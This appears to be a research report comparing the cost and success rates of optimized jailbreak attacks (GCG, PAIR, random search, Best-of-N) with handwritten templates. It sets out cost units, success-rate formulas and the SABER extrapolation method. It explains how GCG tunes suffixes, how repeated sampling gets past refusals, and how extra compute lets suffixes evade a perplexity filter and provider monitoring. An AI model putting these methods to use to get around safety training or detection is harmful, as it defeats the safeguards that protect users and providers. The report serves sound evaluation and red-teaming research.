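# Optimized versus handcrafted attacks on language models, compared at equal cost

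## What are optimized and handcrafted attacks, and why compare their costs?

Companies that release language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons. Some people get around that training by writing a prompt by hand and rewording it until the model complies. Others write a program that searches for a working prompt. In a handcrafted attack, a person writes the prompt. In an optimized attack, a procedure produces the prompt by scoring candidates and building on the better ones.

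Papers usually compare attacks by how often they succeed and report much less about their cost, which can differ greatly. One well-known handcrafted attack consists of eight fixed texts, which a tester sends once each, while the best-known optimized attack scores about a quarter of a million candidates in a single run.

### Targets, judges and success rates

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may output. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also has a "direct" kind, which the term doesn't cover here.) *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues,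 2023) makes the same distinction and adds that a user attacking a chatbot has no need for stealth, while a third party may have to work under tighter constraints.

Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot whose developer trained it never to reveal how a film ends. A customer who talks the chatbot into giving away an ending has jailbroken it. A stranger carries out a prompt injection by planting an instruction in an online review that makes the chatbot give away the ending when it summarizes the review for a customer who wanted no spoilers. The chatbot is the target model. The judge is someone who has seen the films and marks each response as a spoiler or not, though in most papers the judge is another language model. If the customer gets the endings of 20 films out of 50, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%.

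That 40% means little without a counting rule. A chatbot that gives away 20 endings when the customer asks once per film is much leakier than one that gives away 20 after a hundred tries at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates one-shot results, from a single response, from best-of-K results, which take the highest-scoring of up to K responses. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, put the budget into the definition. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ harmful requests, $p_{i,b}$ for the prompt that the attack sends on its $b$-th try, $T$ for the target and $G$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

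$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} G\big(x_i,\,T(p_{i,b})\big)$$

is the share of requests on which at least one of the first $B$ responses succeeds. Each response that the target generates is one target call.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access and scores can only send inputs and see the model's probabilities for possible next words. The most restricted attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

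### What each kind of attack consumes

Researchers have not agreed on one list of attack families. NIST sorts jailbreaks into optimization-based, manual and automated model-based. A taxonomy by He and colleagues, which covers only black-box attacks, sorts them into handcrafted templates, repeated sampling and LLM-driven attacks. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *JailbreakRadar* that earlier papers had studied attacks in isolation or compared only a few, and built another taxonomy from 17 attacks. For counting costs, the useful way to group attacks is by the resources they use.

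A template attack applies the same text or transformation to any request. For example, CipherChat has five templates, and CodeAttack and DeepInception have eight each. He et al. send each template once, with the target's randomness turned off, so a set of eight uses at most eight target calls per request. Once every template has been tried, a larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

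People who craft attacks by trial and error need few calls to the target model, but they put in hours of skilled work. Measuring only target calls and computation leaves those hours out. Template attacks rely on the same kind of work, but someone did it once, in advance.

Repeated sampling, of which Best-of-N is the standard example, sends random variants of a request until one works or the budget runs out. It needs no second model and no gradients, so nearly all of its cost comes from calls to the target model. It doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, so by the definitions above it is neither handcrafted nor optimized.

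In LLM-driven search, a second language model, the attacker model, writes the prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) as a loop in which the attacker model receives the current prompt, the target's response and the judge's verdict, then writes an improved prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) refines PAIR by organizing the search as a tree. Every attempt requires attacker calls and a judge call as well as a target call, and the attacker calls can outnumber the target calls. ReNeLLM, another attack in this family, checks each rewritten request before sending it, and may call the attacker model several times before querying the target.

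Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, scores them, and makes new ones by altering the best. Nasr and colleagues had a language model suggest the alterations. Their reinforcement-learning attack also updates the attacker model's weights after each round of scores, so it requires the computation of a training run. Random search is simpler. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) applied it to a suffix, a string at the end of the prompt, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. The search changes a few tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) at a random position, and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to open its response with agreement. They allowed up to 10,000 iterations and up to ten restarts, though one restart was usually enough. The method needs black-box access with scores.

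Gradient-based search needs white-box access. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. GCG also tunes a suffix, usually one that reads as gibberish. "The response is harmful" is not something a program can differentiate, so GCG uses a stand-in: the loss is the negative log-probability that the model begins its response with a set phrase of agreement. Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens and ran the following loop 500 times:

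1. Compute the gradient once, to estimate how replacing each suffix token with each other token in the vocabulary would change the loss.
2. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of those swaps at random and run the model on each one to get its actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again from the new suffix.

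The gradient matters because checking every swap is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps at every step. GCG tests 512 of them. Even so, a full run comes to

500 steps × 512 candidates = 256,000 candidate evaluations,

plus 500 gradient computations. According to Zou and colleagues, the candidate evaluations are by far the larger part of the work.

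In each of these 256,000 evaluations, the model scores a fixed opening phrase and generates no response. The attacker runs them on a private copy of the model, where no provider can notice or cut off the account. They do not count as target calls in ASR@B, so comparing them with a template attack's eight calls gives a sense of scale, not a true ratio. The number of evaluations also varies between GCG attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues test 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the original number.

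| Family | Class | Access needed | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Handcrafted | Outputs only | One target call per template; the writer's time, once |
| People working by trial and error | Handcrafted | Outputs only | Human time; some target calls |
| Repeated sampling | Neither | Outputs only | Target calls |
| LLM-driven search | Optimized | Outputs only | Target calls, attacker calls, judge readings |
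| Evolutionary and random search | Optimized | Outputs or scores, depending on the version | Target calls or candidate evaluations; sometimes attacker calls |
| Reinforcement learning | Optimized | Outputs, scored by a judge | Target calls, attacker calls, training of the attacker model |
| Gradient-based search | Optimized | White-box | Candidate evaluations and gradients on a private copy |

### Attacks that mix handwriting and search

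The attacks don't fit neatly into the categories in the class column. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a template by hand, then used random search to tune a suffix added to the end. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on all 50 of their test requests, but on Llama-2-Chat-7B the same approach without search succeeded on none. Adding random search raised that to about half, and starting the search from suffixes that had worked on easier requests raised it to all 50. Even the handwritten part involved some optimization, because they chose the template's rules one at a time while checking how each rule changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's probability of agreeing.

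Other attacks also combine manual and automated work. GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people wrote and uses a language model to improve them. Crescendo, which leads a model step by step from innocent questions to a forbidden one, began as a manual technique, and NIST notes that its inventors then automated it with a language model. Zou and colleagues instead added manual work to an automated attack. Where GCG's suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them succeeded.

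This report classifies such hybrids by what happens while the attack runs. An attack is optimized if a procedure scores candidates and builds on the better ones, even if a person wrote the starting text. It is handcrafted if a person's wording reaches the target unchanged, even if that person used measurements to write it. By this rule, the template of Andriushchenko and colleagues is a handcrafted attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the starting point of an optimized attack on Llama-2.

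ReNeLLM is hard to classify because it is a hybrid. Its attacker model rewrites the request, and the attack then places the result inside a scenario that a person designed. He et al. group it with the LLM-driven attacks, and this report does too, but the handwritten scenarios account for some of its success.

### Why the question arose with language models

Nobody asked how optimized and handcrafted attacks on image classifiers compare at equal cost, because the optimized attacks were clearly better. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a small limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attack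 took 40 such steps against a classifier of handwritten digits and seven against a classifier of small photographs. The seven-step attack reduced the photograph classifier to 50% accuracy, even though its designers had trained it against the same attack. Nasr and colleagues write that algorithms of this kind, which need little computation, broke defenses far more effectively than any human could.

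Text does not give an algorithm the same foothold. A pixel can become very slightly brighter, but a token can only become a different token, so the gradient offers a rough guess about a jump instead of a reliable direction for a small step. In mid-2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, a chat model with safety tuning, and neither produced the toxic output they were after in more than 8% of cases. They did not conclude that the model was safe. On test cases where they knew that a working input existed, the searches still failed to find it, and models that accept images as well as text gave way easily when the attack went through the image. They guessed that better text attacks would follow. GCG appeared the next month and succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, and on 56% of them with Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The tasks differ, so the 8% and the 99% do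 not measure the same thing.)

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, that even after GCG, manual attacks still outperform automated ones at finding the worst inputs. They blame both the discreteness of text and the lack of a clear objective: no formula captures "harmful", and the tricks that work best on language models, such as personas, long conversations and social engineering, are hard to express as something to optimize. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) likewise attributes the historical weakness of attacks on language models to the difficulty of optimizing over tokens. Nasr and colleagues call the existing automated attacks slow and expensive and say that expert humans routinely outperform them, even though the team's own tuned searches broke most of the defenses it tested.

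These claims about who finds an attack don't account for differences in effort. Nasr and colleagues themselves complain that researchers tend to run automated attacks on relatively low computing budgets, while an expert in a red-teaming contest can keep trying until the contest ends. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from greater resources. The advantage could also be larger than it looks, if people reach the same success with far fewer attempts.

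### The work factor

Cryptographers have long measured the effort an attacker needs to break a lock or a cipher, which they call its work factor. Whether a password is good enough depends on which attacker its owner expects. A password of four lowercase letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a program making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

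Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They imagine giving two models the same forbidden request, with one complying on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

The cryptographer Matt Blaze, in his afterword to the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, warns against treating a cipher's work factor as the security of the whole system, since a real attacker can also bribe, eavesdrop or exploit a software bug. Researchers make the same mistake with a language model if they measure one costly attack and report the result as the cost of breaking the model. GCG's 256,000 evaluations don't measure a model's resistance if one of eight handwritten templates also works. Any measured cost is only an upper limit on the cost of the least costly attack, and researchers can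 lower that limit only by trying low-cost attacks as well as elaborate ones. They also disagree about whether a high cost should count as security. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker ample computing power, while Ehghaghi and colleagues treat making attacks costly as a legitimate aim of defense.

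## What does an attack cost, and in what units can it be counted?

To state a work factor for a language model, one must first decide what to count. An attacker uses several resources, including calls to the target, computation, money and working hours, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. An attack can use little of one resource and a lot of another.

### The cost ledger

The table lists ten costs relevant to comparing handcrafted and optimized attacks. The last two are harder to quantify than the others, but either can rule out an attack.

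| Cost | How to count it | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses the target generates | Length of each prompt and response |
| Attacker calls | Responses from the model that writes the prompts | Size of that model |
| Judge calls | Verdicts during the attack | Whether the attack needs the verdict, or only the researcher does |
| Tokens | Input plus output, over all calls | Size and price of the model that handles them |
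| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations, over all models | Human work; whose machine does the computing |
| Elapsed time | Minutes from start to success | Speed of the hardware |
| Money | Fees for hosted models, plus hardware | Tools and labor the attacker already has |
| Human hours and skill | Hours worked, by level of experience | Differences between people with the same experience |
| Access required | Outputs only, scores, or weights | How hard that access is to get |
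| Exposure | Flagged calls, lost accounts | Monitoring that outsiders can't see |

Even counting calls to the target model requires a rule for what counts as a call. He et al. count refusals, responses that a filter blocks, and each response in a batch. They also count the responses that some attacks collect while warming up. A looser rule would undercount the calls made by attacks that explore a lot before they start.

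Failures need a rule too. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) criticizes the habit of averaging cost over successful attacks only, since whoever runs the attack pays for the failures as well. Suppose the cinema customer gets 20 film endings on the first try and gives up on the other 30 after ten tries each. The average success took one call. But the customer made 20 + 300 = 320 calls in all, which is 16 for every ending obtained. *TRACE* (2026) states the general rule:

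$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average amount used per request, including failed requests, and $\hat{c}$ is the cost per success. The customer used an average of 6.4 calls per film with an ASR of 0.4, which again gives 16 calls per success. The formula works in any unit, but it assumes that all successes are equally good. The figure of 16 calls doesn't apply to a customer who wants one particular ending that the chatbot never reveals.

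Calls also vary in length, so some researchers count tokens. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens over every call to the attacker, the target and the judge. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before they answer, which a count based on the visible text misses, so the paper takes the hidden-token count from the provider's usage statistics. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests programs that choose which attack to try next, reports the tokens used for attacking separately from those used for choosing.

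Elapsed time is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on equipment. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average of about 3 minutes and 10 seconds per attack. The three calls to an assistant model on the researchers' own graphics processor (GPU) take about 50 seconds each, while the three calls to hosted models take about ten seconds each. A faster GPU would therefore shorten the attack considerably without changing how it works.

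Money depends on the provider's price list. In the same paper, a million output tokens cost 2.19 dollars from DeepSeek R1 and 6.40 dollars from Qwen2.5-Max. It also depends on how the attacker is assumed to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, estimate the price of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. Roughly, they multiply three things:

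price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

The last factor depends on how the attacker tests candidates. An attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, and runs the full test of 103 requests only on the promising ones, would pay an estimated $102 to break Grok 4.5 in chemistry. With the same model, candidates and prices, an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate would pay $719.

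### Fixed and marginal cost

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the tooling, so they present their figures as a relative measure rather than an absolute price. Tooling is a fixed cost, incurred once to develop the attack, while the marginal cost is what each further use adds. A template's cost is almost all fixed, because its author may spend days on the wording but each later use takes a single call. When GCG runs from scratch on each request, almost all of its cost is marginal.

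A count of FLOPs leaves out the one-time human effort of preparing an attack. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their accounting would treat a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks as a zero-FLOP attack. They add that random search and AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack, start from ready-made prompts or suffixes, so the count omits part of what went into those attacks. They defend this accounting by arguing that ready-made text has little practical value, because developers are likely to patch it in newer models.

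When a public jailbreak is patched, attackers have to reword it, but they can often reuse the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues expected widely circulated prompts to fail because of patching, so they reworded public jailbreaks while keeping the underlying ideas. The reworded versions produced universal jailbreaks against two of the four current flagship models they tested.

Counting target calls doesn't solve the problem either. The manual work of developing templates is among the costs that He and colleagues say their method leaves out.

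Copying a published attack has a much lower fixed cost than inventing one. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read papers on jailbreaks and wrote working code for the attacks, taking 28.2 minutes per attack on average. Across 30 attacks, the success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and the overshoots and undershoots nearly canceled out. The system doesn't handle white-box attacks, so these results don't cover GCG. The fixed cost per request also falls as more requests share it, which matters when comparing a reusable template with a search that has to start again for each request.

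### Turning an attack into FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues start from a standard approximation for the cost of a forward pass, in which a model processes a piece of text:

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

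One step of a template attack consists of a response from the target and a verdict from the judge:

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$N_M$ and $N_J$ are the parameter counts of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's response, and $L_J$ is the length of what the judge reads. PAIR adds an attacker model with $N_A$ parameters, which reads and writes $L_A$ tokens per step:

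$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

GCG has no attacker model, but it adds 128 candidate evaluations and a gradient:

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + \beta)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the suffix, and $\beta$ is the compute for the gradient, measured in forward passes. Ehghaghi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3, which is the usual 2 for a backward pass plus 50% for GCG's other operations. The exact value matters little because evaluating the 128 candidates takes far more compute.

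In this worked example, the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. The target generates 250 tokens, the judge reads 2,000, and the request and suffix total 100. These lengths are close to the averages in the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues.

| Part of a step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target's response | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge's verdict | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
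| GCG's candidates and gradient | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 209.6 |

A template step takes 36 TFLOPs, 32 of them for the judge, and a GCG step takes about 246, or roughly 7 times as much compute. Without the judge, a template step takes 4 TFLOPs and a GCG step about 214, or about 53 times as much. A PAIR step also runs an attacker model. If that model has 7 billion parameters and handles 1,000 tokens per step, it adds 14 TFLOPs, for a total of 50 with the judge and 18 without.

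The judge accounts for almost nine tenths of the cost of a template step, and an attacker may not need one. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe it as recording outcomes for evaluation. It also stops the run after a success, but an attacker could read the responses and decide when to stop. Neither the template attack nor GCG uses the verdict to choose its next prompt, since the template attack picks a template at random and GCG follows its loss. PAIR's attacker model does use the verdict. Someone running attacks on thousands of requests would also want an automatic judge, though perhaps not at every step. In the version of random search that Boreiko and colleagues ran, the judge reads responses at only ten points, after the search is over. A fair count would leave out the verdicts that only the researcher needs.

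The formulas count the compute the target uses to write its response but not to read the prompt, so a 500-token template counts the same as a 50-token one. Boreiko and colleagues count input and output tokens alike. By their rule, a 500-token template would raise the target's share of the step from 4 to 12 TFLOPs and lower the ratio from 53 to about 18.

All these ratios are for single steps, and attacks differ in how many steps they take. On the example model, the original GCG setting of 512 candidates and 500 steps takes about 412,000 TFLOPs before generating any responses. Trying eight short templates once each, without a judge, takes 32 TFLOPs, so the full GCG run uses about 13,000 times as much compute.

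### FLOPs or target calls?

Ehghaghi and colleagues give three reasons for using FLOPs. A FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware or on how well the software is tuned. It puts gradients, attacker calls and target calls on one scale. It also converts into energy, time or money through a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract, so they expect a ranking in FLOPs to hold in those units.

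The first two reasons are sound, but the third works only if the same factor applies to every part of an attack, and often it doesn't. Suppose a hosted target of the size in the example charges one cent per response, while an attacker call on the attacker's own machine costs a twentieth of a cent in electricity. One attack makes ten target calls and no attacker calls. Another makes two target calls and 20 attacker calls. The second uses about seven times as many FLOPs (288 TFLOPs against 40), yet it costs 3 cents while the first costs 10. FLOPs don't determine time either, because a GPU can score GCG's candidates in parallel but must generate a response one token at a time. Ehghaghi and colleagues concede that FLOPs may not reflect such constraints.

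He and colleagues prefer to count target calls rather than FLOPs. They argue that every black-box attack has to call the target and that anyone can count the calls. They object that nobody outside the company knows how many FLOPs a closed model uses, and that a single FLOP total hides how often the attacker called the target.

Outsiders can't compute the absolute number of FLOPs for an attack on a closed model, because they don't know $N_M$, but they can often still compare attacks. If two attacks use only the target, $N_M$ cancels out and the ratio of their FLOPs is the ratio of their tokens. If one of them also uses a small attacker model, the unknown $N_M$ matters less as the target gets larger. With a target of 800 billion parameters, a response takes 400 TFLOPs, and PAIR's attacker adds only 14. Against a very large target, counting FLOPs is close to counting the target's tokens, so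 the two camps would mostly agree.

The objection about contact with the target is stronger. Suppose an attacker runs the full GCG search on a private copy of an open model and then sends the resulting suffix once to a closed one. That takes 412,000 TFLOPs and one target call, while the eight templates take 32 TFLOPs and up to eight calls. The templates are 13,000 times cheaper in one unit and eight times more expensive in the other. (The two attacks need not succeed equally often, and suffixes transferred in this way frequently fail.)

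Contact with the target model matters because providers limit how fast a user can send prompts, look for abuse and suspend accounts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) makes this its main reply to FLOPs accounting, since each target call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, while computation done elsewhere does not. If each call had an independent 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker would get through eight calls unnoticed 92% of the time, but 100 calls only 37% of the time. Nobody has established the real percentage, and Menon and Cheng say the effectiveness of particular detection methods still needs to be evaluated.

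The score they propose shows how hard it is to build this risk into a single number. A successful attack scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of target calls after the first and $N$ is here the maximum number of such calls. A failed attack scores zero. But they set the maximum separately for each attack, at 250 steps for GCG and 20 for PAIR, so a PAIR attack that uses its whole allowance loses as much as a GCG attack that uses more than ten times as many steps. All three of PAIR's scores are exactly 80% of its ordinary ASR, which means that the new score adds no information about PAIR. GCG loses 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points for its optimization steps, even though an attacker would normally run those on a private copy.

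Target calls also differ in how suspicious they look. Boreiko and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text with very unusual pairs of neighboring tokens. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of ordinary random search from 82% to zero and that of GCG from 36% to zero. PAIR, which writes normal sentences, stayed at 4%. When the researchers adapted random search to the filter, its success rate recovered to 63%. In one example, the suffix that passed the filter took about 6,000 TFLOPs to find, compared with 100 for an ordinary one. An attacker can thus use more computation to make an attack less suspicious, but a count of target calls would not reflect the extra computation or the lower chance of being blocked.

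The choice of unit can change which version of an attack is best. In Best-of-N, an attacker can send ten different variants of a prompt once each or request ten responses to the same variant. Both plans use ten target calls, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) explains that the model has to process every new prompt from the beginning, while it can keep a repeated prompt in memory. If reading a prompt takes as much computation as writing a response, the first plan takes 20 units of computation and the second takes 11. An attacker who counts calls should never repeat a variant, but one who counts FLOPs should, according to the paper's fitted model, request about four responses to each.

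The better unit therefore depends on where the target runs. For a closed model behind a paid interface, target calls are risky, and the provider can observe them and cut them off. For an open model on the attacker's own machine, no one limits the calls, $N_M$ is public, and FLOPs describe the effort better. He and colleagues argue for treating target calls as scarce, but their argument applies much less to the open models that make up most of their main comparison.

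### Comparing attacks without choosing a unit

The choice of unit makes no difference when one attack Pareto-dominates another, meaning that it reaches the same success rate, costs no more on any measure and costs less on at least one. An attacker who cares only about those measures would prefer the dominant attack, however they weigh the measures against each other.

He and colleagues apply this test to target calls and attacker calls. For each attack, they find the smallest target-call budget that reaches a given ASR, then record the average number of attacker calls used within that budget. These are three of their results for a 60% ASR on Llama-3.1-8B:

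| Attack | Target-call budget | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |

PAIR dominates GPTFuzzer because it needs fewer calls of both kinds, but neither PAIR nor ReNeLLM dominates the other. Attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires deciding how much each resource is worth.

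Switching from PAIR to ReNeLLM saves at most 12 target calls per request and adds about 10 attacker calls. It can lower the attacker's total cost only if a target call costs at least 0.86 times as much as an attacker call. The true threshold is higher, because PAIR often succeeds before reaching its maximum of 13 target calls. An attacker who fears losing an account would probably choose ReNeLLM, while one who runs both models on the same machine might prefer PAIR.

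The result of a Pareto comparison depends on which costs it includes. He et al. count ReNeLLM's checks on its rewritten prompts as neither target calls nor attacker calls, although a separate model carries them out. Including them would make ReNeLLM compare less favorably. Adding more costs also makes dominance rarer, because an attack with the lowest cost on any one measure can't be dominated. For example, a template may require fewer target calls, attacker calls and FLOPs than an automated search, but not dominate it once the hours spent writing the template are counted.

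## Can success rates from different papers be compared at all?

Comparing attacks at equal cost requires a success rate for each attack, and success rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rankings of attacks and models rely on numbers that measure different things or measure the right thing badly. Both problems also occur within single papers.

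### What a success rate estimates

Researchers test an attack on 50 or 100 requests to estimate how often it would succeed on harmful requests in general. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, what an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on a threat model, which specifies what counts as a success, which requests an attacker might make, and under what conditions the attacker works. The estimate also depends on the counting rule, such as one-shot or best-of-K.

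They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a good estimate of its quantity. A judge that makes systematic mistakes violates this condition, and so does a set of "harmful" requests that are mostly harmless. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

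### One response against hundreds

Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of coherence in the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation. This attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings with which the target generates text, such as the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the paper reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and kept the highest-scoring one. GCG got a single response, from its final suffix. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

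$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, for example by using 392 of the 500 suffixes that it produces along the way.

To find out how much the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. They used the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, the original test set, and sampled 49 responses to each request under each setting. One-shot success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more. A small chance is often enough with 49 tries, since a request with a 5% chance per response succeeds at least once 92% of the time.

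They also varied how the response was selected. In the original paper, a separate scoring model picked one response, and the judge evaluated only that one. If the judge selects instead, the request counts as a success whenever the judge accepts any of the responses. Using the separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly, so the number of responses explains far more of the 89% than the selection method does.

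If extra tries help this much, an attack should have to beat simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues gave each of their 17 attacks about 50 tries, but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded. The best of the 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many elaborate attacks did no better than repetition.

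Repetition also works at ordinary temperatures, not just at the unusually high 2.0. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama-2-7B refused all 50 unmodified requests when asked once. When it generated 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models, the strictest of three judges counted half of the requests as successful. An informal check by hand found that about 42% succeeded.

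Changing the number of responses allowed can also reverse a ranking. The same paper compared DeepInception, a handwritten template, with an attack in which the target model repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one response, and rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five independent starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

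### Why a one-shot rate can't be scaled up

It would be convenient to convert a one-shot rate into a best-of-100 rate with a formula. Suppose that request $i$ has a fixed chance $\theta_i$ of success on each try, and that tries are independent. Then the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^B\right]$$

This formula needs every $\theta_i$, and a one-shot ASR gives only their average. Suppose the average is 2%. If every request has a 2% chance of success per attempt, ASR@100 is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If a fifth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, ASR@100 is about 20%, because at least one of the 100 attempts almost always succeeds on each request in that fifth. The table adds a third case, in which most requests are very hard, a few are easy, and none is impossible.

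| How the chances are spread | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| A fifth have 10%, the rest 0% | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| A smooth spread from very hard to easy | 2% | 13% | 39% | 61% |

The last two rows are almost the same after ten tries and about 40 percentage points apart after 1,000. A success rate after many tries can't be converted back to a one-shot rate either. An ASR@100 of 20% fits the second row, but it also fits a model on which every request has a 0.22% chance of succeeding on each try, about a ninth of that row's one-shot rate. Readers can convert between the two rates only if a paper publishes how often each request succeeded.

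### Predicting a large budget from a small test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread from a small test and use it to predict success at a large budget. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (The third row of the table uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 9.8$.) It works in three steps:

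1. Make $n$ tries at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely.
3. Extrapolate to a larger budget $B$ with the formula

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}B \approx (1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{B}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The left side is the share of requests that have not succeeded after $B$ tries. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed, so this share shrinks slowly.

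For one of their attacks, which randomly scrambles and capitalizes letters, the fitted $\alpha$ against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was 0.37. If the attack has succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 tries, the formula predicts that it will still have failed on $25\% \times 0.1^{0.37}$, or about 11%, after 1,000 tries, for an ASR of 89%. Feng and colleagues predicted 89.4% for this attack and measured 92.6%.

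They tested 12 combinations of attack, target and judge on 159 requests, and made 10,000 real tries at each request to check the predictions against. SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@B, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, but a request with a 0.5% chance of success per try would fail all 100 tries 61% of the time.

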